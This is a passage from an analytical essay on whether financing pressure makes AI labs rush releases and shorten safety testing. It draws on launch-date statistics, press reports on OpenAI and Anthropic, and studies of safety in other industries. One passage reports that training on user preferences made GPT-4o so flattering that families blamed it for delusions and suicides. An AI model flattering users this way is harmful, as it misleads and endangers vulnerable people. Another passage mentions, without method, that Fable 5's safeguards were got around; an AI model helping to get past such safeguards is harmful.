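| OpenAI, $40 billion round | 31 March 2025 | o3, 16 April | 16 days after |
| Anthropic, $13 billion round | 2 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September | 27 days after |
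| Anthropic, $30 billion round | 12 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | 7 days before |
| OpenAI, $122 billion round | March 2026 | GPT-5.4, March | Same month |
| Anthropic, $65 billion round | May 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 9 to 39 days after |
| Anthropic, confidential IPO filing | 1 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 8 days after |
| OpenAI, confidential IPO filing | June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Same month |
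| Anthropic, public IPO filing | 26 October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | 14 days after |
| OpenAI, first $11 billion of the autumn round | 6 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber, 5 November | 1 day before |
| Anthropic, start of IPO roadshow | 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | 1 day before |
| Anthropic, IPO priced | 18 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | 9 days before |

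In at least twelve of the thirteen rows, the release came within 30 days of the financing step. Releases would often fall that close to a financing step by chance, so the pattern is weaker than it looks.

Suppose a lab makes eight major releases a year at random times. It then averages 8 × 30/365, or 0.66, releases every 30 days. The chance of no release in a given 30 days is exp(−0.66), or 52%, so there is a 48% chance that at least one release falls in the 30 days before a given funding round. The chance that at least one falls within 30 days before or after the round is 1 − exp(−8 × 60/365), or 73%.

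Labs don't release models at random, but OpenAI's actual release dates give almost the same result. In 2025 it released eight models (o3-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, gpt-oss, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2). On 47% of the days that year, OpenAI had released one of them in the previous 30 days. On 76% of the days, there was a release within about a month, before or after. A funding round on a randomly chosen date that year would therefore probably have fallen near a model release.

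At a 73% chance per row, nine or ten of the thirteen rows should have a release within 30 days. Twelve do, but the rows overlap. Fable 5.2 appears three times and Fable 5 twice, so a single coincidence can account for several rows. Labs have also been releasing models more often. At twelve releases a year, the chance per row is 86%, and about eleven rows should have a release within 30 days. The count also depends on which models are considered major. A stricter list might leave out GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra specialized for security work.

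In five of the rows, the release came after the financing step. Investors may have seen those models early, but the lab didn't need to launch them to get the money.

### The two closest dates

Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The next day, it announced its roadshow, the round of presentations that a company gives to investors before an IPO (Anthropic, 2026). Fund managers therefore met a company with a new flagship model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the model as up to 30% faster than its predecessor and cheaper to use.

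The timing was probably deliberate. But Anthropic chose both dates, and it could have delayed the roadshow until the model was ready rather than rushing the model. It also had a legal reason to launch first. A company selling shares has to tell buyers about anything important, so launching a flagship model halfway through the sale might have meant revising the prospectus. Almost any launch date also falls close to some other event. For example, Fable 5.2 was Anthropic's first release since an outside report on how much AI was speeding up its research, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026).

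OpenAI's one-day gap is even weaker evidence. GPT-6 Cyber came out on a Thursday, and Deutscher reported that investors wired their $11 billion the next day. But OpenAI had asked them to commit by 30 October, so most had presumably decided a week before the launch.

It is also unclear how much a well-timed launch helps. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, reported speculation that demand for OpenAI's shares might fall if Anthropic went public first. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* said the order of the IPOs mattered little because Wall Street already knew both companies well, but added that "momentum matters at the margins".

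### What would count as evidence?

Even if releases do cluster around funding rounds, that would not show that labs had moved them for the sake of money, because a lab may time its funding round to suit the model. Investors pay more for a lab's shares when its latest model is selling well.

In September 2026, OpenAI seems to have been trying to raise money on the strength of models it had already released. 凤凰网's *OpenAI洽谈新一轮融资，估值超1.2万亿美元* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI was in early talks with investors while its revenue was growing faster after the release of GPT-5.6 and Astra. Run-rate revenue had risen 20% in a month, mainly because of GPT-5.6, and investors had approached OpenAI. They were offering a valuation of about $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*.

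A launch date that moved with a fundraising date would be better evidence. If a lab brought a funding round forward by two months and an already planned launch moved with it, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. A planned launch that slipped when fundraising was postponed could be just as revealing. OpenAI's decision to put off its IPO until 2027 removed one reason to impress investors in 2026, but it is a poor test because OpenAI still had other investors to impress. It immediately sought $30 billion from private investors instead, as Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*.

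Testing times would be better evidence still. If a lab consistently tested models for fewer weeks when a funding round was near, even after allowing for what rivals were doing, the pattern would be hard to explain without the fundraising. Labs rarely publish when testing began and ended, so outsiders can't check.

Launch dates alone may never settle the question, which leaves the accounts of people who were there. Even if funding pressure had a large effect, raising the chance of a release in the 30 days before a round from 48% to 80%, it would take about 15 separate rounds to have a good chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The table lists eight rounds for OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

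### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July, the Washington Post described how the company had tested it (the Sun Journal reprinted the article). OpenAI had recently adopted tests for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to use them.

Three people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. The testers finished in one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

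A member of the testing team confirmed that the tests took one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team had said afterwards that it should not do this again. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

Testing extended beyond that week. More than 100 outside red-teamers worked on versions of the model from early March until late June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. Some of that work therefore came after the launch, though OpenAI had held back some audio and video features while safety work on them continued. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch.

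OpenAI had enough money for testers and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars booking them in several cities so that they could start as soon as the model was ready. But they lacked time, because the final version arrived shortly before a release date that OpenAI's leaders wanted to keep.

In April the team had agreed with those leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This sensible precaution meant that a bad result would not necessarily delay the launch.

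The article doesn't explain why the launch had to be in May. It reports accusations that OpenAI's leaders put commercial interests ahead of public safety, which could mean pressure from investors, customers or rivals. Google opened its annual developer conference the day after the launch, so competition is the obvious guess. William Saunders, a former research engineer, complained that safety work was rushed to meet a "shipping date", but he had resigned in February, so he could not have seen GPT-4o's final tests.

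OpenAI's next funding round closed 142 days after the launch, so comparing launch dates with funding dates would miss the best-documented case of rushed testing.

### Days instead of months for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper spoke to eight people, some OpenAI staff and others outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025).

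The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, while testers of the new o3 model had only days. The evaluation group METR, which tested o3 before its release, said publicly that it had had "relatively little time", according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. METR's statement is unusually good evidence because the group made it under its own name.

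OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that automated tests had helped it find a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply has some merit, because OpenAI knew much less about what to expect from GPT-4, and by 2025 it had sets of tests that it could rerun on each new model in hours.

But in the simple model of the last section, the remaining risk depends on the speed of testing multiplied by its length, so OpenAI would have had to test 26 times as fast to be as thorough in one week as in six months. Automation may achieve that for questions testers already know how to ask, but it helps less with finding dangers nobody has thought of. TechBriefly relays a claim that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months.

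OpenAI did not always run the most demanding tests either. It had promised to train special versions of its models, for example on biological data, to see how dangerous they could become if misused. The Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI had also tested unfinished versions of some models, which a former technical employee called bad practice. The company said these were almost identical to the versions it released.

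The sources said the motives were to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI and to meet demand. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* quotes a tester who said "they want it out faster" because more people wanted the model.

Demand is a financial motive in the sense that a lab loses sales when it delays a release, but a company with plenty of cash would want those sales too. In the formula for testing time, the tester was talking about *g*, the revenue a lab loses in each week of delay. A shortage of money works through *f*, the damage that delay does to the lab's funding, and nothing in the tester's remark suggests that OpenAI was worried about *f*.

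OpenAI was raising money at the time. It signed its $40 billion deal with SoftBank on 31 March 2025, 11 days before the Financial Times report and 16 days before it released o3, so the talks and the tests may well have overlapped. But SoftBank's payments did not depend on any model, so OpenAI would still have received all the money if it had released o3 two months later. A delay might have made the next investors less enthusiastic, but none of the eight people is on record as saying so.

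### GPT-5.2 and the code red

The strongest evidence that a lab moved a release concerns GPT-5.2. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on a popular public ranking. On 1 December Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The Verge reported that OpenAI then moved the release of GPT-5.2 from later in December to the 9th (cited in Sun, 2025). The model came out on the 11th, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

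Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reproduces a Wall Street Journal article in which people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI executives had overruled employees who asked for more time to make the model better. "Better" could mean safer, faster or more accurate. The article does not mention anyone asking for more safety testing or OpenAI dropping any.

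Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". OpenAI said that selected customers had been trying the model for several weeks. Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that this would mean OpenAI had finished the model before Altman's memo.

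Both accounts could be true. A model that was in development for months can still come out two weeks earlier than planned, and Simo didn't say when OpenAI had originally meant to launch it. If The Verge is right, the launch moved by 20 days at most. Customer trials also don't replace red-teaming, because customers mostly want to know whether the model can do their work.

The Wall Street Journal article said that if OpenAI kept losing ground, it might be unable to pay for its huge computing contracts and could struggle to stay in business. This was the reporters' own analysis of the stakes, and they did not attribute it to Altman or to anyone who had seen him choose the date.

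Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, summarized the same article by writing that Altman "seems to be panicking" about raising the cash to pay for OpenAI's deals. The reporters had described a risk, but Keegan presented it as Altman's own worry. Anyone collecting examples of financing pressure could easily mistake Keegan's version for testimony.

Other evidence is mixed. Altman's memo postponed work on advertising, which could have brought in money from the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying. A chief executive worried mainly about next quarter's cash would be unlikely to postpone that work. But a lab that expects to raise money again soon may prefer user growth to early revenue if investors reward growth, and OpenAI did raise $122 billion the following March. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, was among those who had pushed for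 more resources for ChatGPT, though she was arguing about where to spend money, not about a launch date.

SoftBank's last $22.5 billion arrived 15 days after GPT-5.2 came out, but OpenAI had met SoftBank's condition for the money in October, so the timing is weak evidence that the payment depended on the release.

The code red may have affected safety more through changes to training than through earlier releases or shorter testing. Altman told staff to make "better use of user signals", which meant training models on the answers that users preferred. An earlier version of this method had helped make GPT-4o so flattering that families later blamed it for delusions and suicides. Some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, but engineers continued using it because users loved the results. OpenAI says it has since limited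 the influence of such signals.

### What people have said about investors

Two court filings from 2025 connect money and safety at OpenAI more directly, but neither shows that investors influenced a launch. In April, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that OpenAI would have an incentive to cut corners on safety if the nonprofit gave up control. They knew the company well, but this was a prediction about its incentives, not an account of something they had seen.

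The other filing is about GPT-4o. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company had hurried the model out to beat Google, and they linked its release to the rise in OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion. These are one side's allegations, though, and OpenAI did not reach $300 billion until March 2025, after it had released several other models. Even if GPT-4o raised the valuation, that wouldn't show that OpenAI had chosen the release date with investors in mind.

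The lack of direct testimony is weaker evidence of innocence than it may seem, because the people who talk to reporters about testing are mostly testers. They know how many days they had and what reasons managers gave them, but they rarely hear executives talk to investors. A manager who wants staff to work through the weekend is also more likely to mention a competitor such as Google than an investor such as SoftBank.

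In its prospectus for investors, Mowshowitz writes, Anthropic plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Anthropic may have thought investors would dislike a promise to give up revenue. But it had recently kept its best model off the market for two months, during which it raised more money than ever before.

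### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to about 40 organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, for defensive security work only, and offered to cover the first $100 million of their costs.

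Anthropic was reportedly preparing for an IPO when it decided not to put its strongest model on general sale. The model was still being held back when the company raised $65 billion in May and filed its confidential draft for the IPO on 1 June. *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) collects several explanations for the decision besides the official one.

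Richard Whaling, of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's worries about misuse but suspected that Anthropic also lacked the computing capacity to serve such a large model to everyone. This is plausible, because early estimates put the price for participants at about five times that of Opus, Anthropic's previous best model, and the company was already short of compute that spring.

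Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, called the program responsible but also "pretty great brand-building", because it would appeal to the security chiefs of large companies. The program put Anthropic's most impressive product in front of some of its most valuable customers. It is harder to say how much this helped with investors, because the company was already attractive to them. Its run-rate revenue had jumped by 58% in March, before the announcement.

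Anthropic's next steps fit the safety explanation best. On 2 June it gave about 150 more organizations access to Claude Mythos and said it expected to release models of this class within weeks, once their safeguards were complete, according to Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that blocked questions about cybersecurity and biology, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the public*. Only trusted partners had access to Mythos 5, the less restricted version.

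A shortage of compute can't explain that difference. Anthropic says the current Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so serving either should take about the same amount of compute. A shortage may still have affected how long everyone else had to wait. The danger wasn't invented for marketing, since the partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 critical flaws by June.

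The delay also did fairly little harm to Anthropic's business. The company had raised $30 billion in February and could not keep up with demand for its existing products. It thought rivals might need another 6 to 12 months to release similar models, so it was unlikely to lose its lead by waiting nine weeks. Investors could judge Mythos Preview by its published results and the partners' comments before a general release. Similarly, though on a smaller scale, OpenAI held back GPT-2 in February 2019 over fears of misuse and received $1 billion from Microsoft that July.

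So a lab heading for a huge funding round can hold back its best model and still get the money. We can't tell from Mythos Preview whether a lab with three months of cash and no lead would do the same.

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Officials had pointed to a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the workaround minor and said it would probably work on other companies' models too. Longer testing might have caught it, but nobody has shown that Anthropic cut its tests short to launch soon after its IPO filing. Keegan cites a Wall Street Journal report that the order followed conversations between officials and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, whose researchers had got past some of the safeguards. Amazon was one of Anthropic's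 largest investors and had billions of dollars at stake in the IPO.

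## What do other industries show about money shortages and safety?

Companies in other industries tend to have more accidents when they are short of money. The increase is usually modest, around 10% for a large fall in cash, and it is harder to find among the biggest companies. Deadlines may matter more. In one disputed study, drugs that the US regulator approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems about three times as often as other drugs.

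Researchers studying these industries can sometimes separate the effects of financing pressure from those of competition, which is very hard to do at AI labs. Ideally, a researcher would take two identical companies, choose one at random to receive extra money, and count the accidents at both. The companies would still face the same rivals, so any difference in accidents would come from the money.

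### Sudden changes in cash

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, came fairly close to this ideal. They combined government injury records from 2002 to 2009 for 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts, for the same years, of the 2,251 companies that owned them. Then they looked at three events that changed some companies' cash but not others'.

| Event | Companies whose cash changed | Injuries after a large change in cash |
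|---|---|---|
| In 2004 the US briefly cut its tax on profits brought home from abroad, from 35% to 5.25% | Those with foreign profits, which had more cash | 8.7% fewer |
| Lending dried up in 2007 and 2008 | Those with large debts about to fall due, which had less cash | 11.9% more |
| Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, then fell | Oil producers, which had more cash when prices rose (counting only their non-oil workplaces) | 8.4% fewer |

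In each case, Cohn and Wardlaw compared these companies' workplaces with similar ones elsewhere. They also removed any change in injuries that affected a whole industry in a given year, so fiercer competition among all steelmakers in 2005, for example, would not distort the result. Their results isolate the effect of financing pressure much better than any known evidence about AI labs does.

A "large change" here means one standard deviation of cash flow, or about $146 million a year for a company with $1 billion of assets. The actual events changed cash flow by less than that. The tax cut lowered injury rates by about 2.4%, and the 8.7% in the table is an estimate of the effect a large change would have had.

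The tax cut provides the most convincing evidence of the three events, because injury rates in the two groups of workplaces had followed almost the same path beforehand. But when Cohn and Wardlaw compared only workplaces in the same industry, the result was no longer statistically significant under one of their two methods. Before the lending crisis, injury rates in the two groups were already following different paths. The oil result comes from 150 workplaces at 19 companies. However, the three events were largely unrelated, so a flaw in one would not explain why all three results are in the same direction.

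In one study, a company's debt was a better guide to its safety than its cash. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries on average, but the relationship disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. A large increase in a company's debt relative to its assets was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year, though the researchers did not treat this as strong evidence that debt was the cause.

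The savings may not have benefited the companies. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that each injury cost a company about $99,000 of its market value, but warned that the figure depends on many assumptions.

### Being rich and in a hurry

A company can also become less safe because business is good. When the price of copper rises, a copper mine has more money for safety equipment, but it loses more revenue when it stops work to fix a hazard.

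In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) compared how cash shortages and strong demand affected safety in American metal mines. They found that injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially when metal prices went up. But injuries fell when a mine had more cash and its output was no more valuable. Cash shortages therefore made mines more dangerous, but strong demand usually had a larger effect.

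In the earlier formula for testing time, a higher metal price raises *g*, the revenue lost per week of delay, while a shortage of money raises *f*. If AI labs are like mines, they may hurry most when demand is high, even though they have plenty of money at that point. This fits the o3 tester's remark about demand.

### Faulty products and airline accidents

Product recalls are a closer comparison than workplace injuries, because a faulty AI model mostly hurts customers and outsiders rather than the company's own staff. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more severe recalls.

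Kini and colleagues based two of their tests on sudden falls in cash flow across an industry. These falls help to show that money was the cause, but they isolate financing pressure less well than the tax cut did, because they also hit rivals and may change how those rivals compete. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of faults, since somebody has to notice a fault and act on it. A company short of money might put off an expensive recall, in which case the researchers would have underestimated the effect.

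The best-known study of money and product safety is about airlines. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accident rates of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (operating profit as a share of sales). She compared each year's accident rate with the previous year's margin, because a crash can cause a loss.

An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline with its own record, so it probably wasn't only due to good managers making some airlines both more profitable and safer.

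Most of the effect seems to have come from smaller airlines. For those with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, the effect was two to three times as strong as the average. For the six largest, including American, Delta and United, Rose found no clear effect. Accidents are so rare that this difference could be chance, but it was much clearer in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer incidents. More profitable large airlines reported more incidents, perhaps because they were more willing to report them.

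Rose suggested that large airlines might find it easier to raise money, or that the aviation regulator might watch them more closely. But her study can't fully separate the effect of money from the effect of competition, because an airline that loses passengers to a new competitor has a lower margin and also a stronger reason to cut corners to win them back.

BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's results were close to its profit target. For every 10% that results differed from the target, in either direction, an accident became 7% less likely.

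Madsen's result makes more sense if managers cut corners when they think a little more effort will get them to the target, and stop once it is out of reach. If a shortage of money alone made airlines less safe, those in the worst financial shape should have been the most dangerous.

### Just meeting the forecast

Stock-market analysts forecast what a listed company will earn each quarter, and its share price can fall sharply if the company misses the forecast by even a penny. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel report in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that companies that just met or narrowly beat their forecasts had about 12% more injuries than other companies.

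UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a study of 868 companies from 2002 to 2011. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at companies that just met their earnings forecasts, meaning they beat them by no more than two cents a share, compared with 3.69 at the rest.

Caskey and Ozel found signs of two causes. At companies that just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where staff had produced more per person, which suggests faster work or longer hours. Injuries were also higher where the company had cut optional spending. Companies don't report safety spending separately, so nobody could check whether the cuts included it.

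Caskey and Ozel's comparison group includes companies that missed their forecasts by a penny, whose managers probably felt just as much pressure as managers at companies that met theirs. The result may therefore reflect what companies did to reach the target more than how much pressure they were under.

The effect was weaker where injuries cost the company more: in heavily unionized industries, in states with expensive injury insurance, and at companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Investor pressure evidently does less damage when others can penalize the company for accidents.

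Other researchers have since found similar patterns. UCLA Anderson Review lists a 2023 study in which injuries were 10% higher at companies targeted by short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall. A 2022 study found that companies close to their earnings forecasts released 15% more toxic pollution. But a 2020 study found that safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought listed companies and took them off the stock market. The companies no longer had quarterly forecasts to meet, and their new owners may have wanted a clean safety record to show buyers at the next IPO.

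That last result gives some reason to think an approaching IPO could make a lab more careful. But Anthropic has already had its IPO and now has analysts' forecasts to meet.

Lenders can create similar pressure. A loan contract usually includes covenants, which are promises such as keeping total debt below a certain level. If the company breaks one, its lenders can demand their money back, which gives them a strong say in how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became less safe after companies broke covenants, and attributed this to pressure to cut costs. Of the situations covered here, breaking a covenant is the most like an AI lab missing a funding condition. It could become directly relevant to OpenAI, which plans to borrow.

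### Drug approvals just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines in the United States, collect fees from drug companies. In return, the FDA had to decide on most applications within a fixed time. If it missed too many deadlines, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for the staff who check whether drugs are safe.

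Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, showed that the deadlines affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. Before the law, approvals of ordinary drugs did not bunch around month 10 or month 12 of review. Under the new 12-month deadline, they jumped in month 12. After Congress shortened the deadline to 10 months in 1997, the jump moved to month 10. Nobody has found an AI launch date that moved with a funding date in this way.

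The claim that the hurry made drugs less safe is more controversial. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of others. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the FDA said it couldn't reproduce these numbers, and a senior official objected that the agency approved the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline.

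Carpenter admitted some mistakes and published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives them as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Those are only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few misclassified drugs could change the result a lot. The 88 drugs are only 28% of the total, so Carpenter and the FDA official were clearly counting differently.

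The 2012 study followed 337 drugs and reached a similar conclusion. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 3.3 times the odds of later getting a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's strongest, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the FDA had more reason to worry about missing a deadline, which everyone could see and would soon cost it money, than about making a bad decision, which might take years to discover.

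Faster reviews do not seem to be dangerous in general. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant change in the rate of black-box warnings after the 1992 law. Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had disputed Carpenter's figures, co-wrote it. *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* found no link between review time and serious side effects after allowing for factors such as how new the drug was. But *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) counted 26.7 new warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs after the law, up from 21.2 before it.

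These results can all be true. The fees also paid for many more reviewers, so the FDA could work faster on average without being less careful. A reviewer two weeks from a deadline could still have rushed the end of the review.

People also rush to meet deadlines that have no money attached. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators issued 18.6% of the approvals in December, more than twice the monthly average. American approvals also jumped in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals in the week before Lunar New Year.

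None of these regulators had a formal December target, so Cohen and colleagues think staff were finishing pending work before a break. The drugs they approved in December later had more reported side effects, hospitalizations and deaths. Cohen told the Wall Street Journal's *FDA's deadline problem?* (2020) that there were about twice as many adverse effects.

Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the December drugs were more complicated or that companies had timed their applications. The problem was worse in years when regulators had approved few drugs before December. But counts of side effects depend partly on how many people take a drug and how many report problems. The researchers also couldn't measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner.

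The December rush is relevant to AI because it shows that a deadline can put pressure on safety work, whatever the reason for the date. OpenAI created such a deadline when it invited staff to a launch party for GPT-4o before testing had begun. If financing pressure shortens testing at AI labs, it may do so mainly by leading executives to set a release date they are then reluctant to move.

### When plenty of cash makes things worse

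Rich companies don't always make the most careful decisions, so a shortage of money isn't the only problem. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) found an example of this in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, where they compared young drug companies, which had never successfully developed a drug, with large established ones.

*Organizational Scope and Investment* covers 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. Young companies were more likely than established ones to move a drug from Phase I, which mainly tests whether it is safe, to Phase II, which tests whether it works. But their drugs had much weaker results in Phase II and were less likely to go further. The young companies had advanced drugs that an established company would have dropped.

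This was strongest among early-stage companies with a lot of cash. Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation is that managers don't want to give up their only promising drug, whereas a company with several can more easily abandon one. Cash presumably let the young companies carry on without persuading new investors that the drug was any good.

The need to raise money can be a useful check, and a company with years of cash doesn't face it. Some economists similarly argue that debt forces managers to run a company efficiently. In a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe, companies with more debt had fewer safety violations, but Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the sample was small and that violations are not the same as injuries.

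With about $240 billion, Anthropic could keep working on a disappointing model for a long time before any investor could stop it. But the young drug companies' mistake was to pay for more tests on drugs that didn't warrant them, not to skip tests. That is more like a lab refusing to abandon a bad model than a lab testing a good one for two weeks instead of four.

### How much of this applies to AI labs?

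AI labs face the same conditions that led other companies to cut back on safety. Safety work is hard for investors to see, and its benefits take time to appear. Labs also have deadlines set by customers, conferences or share sales.

The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI labs. In the earlier model of testing time, a 10% increase in the chance of a harmful failure corresponds to losing about three days out of ten weeks of testing, while a tripling, as in Carpenter's corrected figures, corresponds to losing five and a half weeks. If labs respond to a shortage of cash as ordinary companies do, the loss would be closer to three days, which outsiders could not detect from a list of launch dates.

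There are also only a few leading labs, and their chief executives can set launch dates themselves, so an average over 2,251 companies is a poor guide to what one chief executive will do. Rose's results suggest that large companies are less sensitive to money, but it is unclear whether this applies to OpenAI, which gets as much attention as the largest airlines did but depends on outside money as a small airline might.

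Labs also face fewer outside checks. Airlines had to meet federal safety rules throughout the period Rose studied, and drug companies can't sell a new medicine without approval, but a lab can launch a model without a regulator's approval. Caskey and Ozel found the strongest effects where companies paid least for injuries, so financing pressure could do more damage at a lab than at a factory. The drug studies may also understate the risk, because the FDA doesn't earn anything from sales of the drugs it reviews, whereas a lab tests its own product and then sells it.

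On the other hand, a lab can fix or withdraw a model much faster than a carmaker can recall a car. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone within days of launching them. This speed limits the harm from faults that testers missed, but it also makes launching first and fixing things later more tempting. A lab can't fix or withdraw the copies people have downloaded of models like OpenAI's gpt-oss, and withdrawing a model can't undo a cyberattack that has already happened.

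Most of the injuries in these studies were sprains, cuts and falls, which are common enough for researchers to count. The worst failures that AI labs test for are rare or have never happened, so a 10% rise in ordinary injuries is weak evidence about them. Rose looked at fatal crashes separately and estimated that profits had a larger effect on them than on accidents overall, but there were so few fatal crashes that the estimate was very imprecise.

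## What keeps investors away from the release decision?

No regulator has to approve a new model before OpenAI or Anthropic launches it, so the power to hold one back depends on each lab's own rules. Outside investors can't order a launch at either company. A trust and the founders choose all of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit chooses OpenAI's. One of the nonprofit's committees can also stop a release. But these rules don't require investors to provide money, so they protect a lab with plenty of cash much better than one that is running out.

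### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's executives and staff decide when to release a model, and the board of directors oversees them. To control releases, investors would therefore have to control the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the five classes of shares that prevent this:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
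|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
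| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Going public reduced investors' formal say. Before the IPO, holders of preferred shares, the kind private investors usually buy, elected one of the seven directors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trust and the founders together can now elect every director. Public investors bought about 6% of the company in the IPO, but they would have little voting power even if they owned far more. Anthropic warned Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

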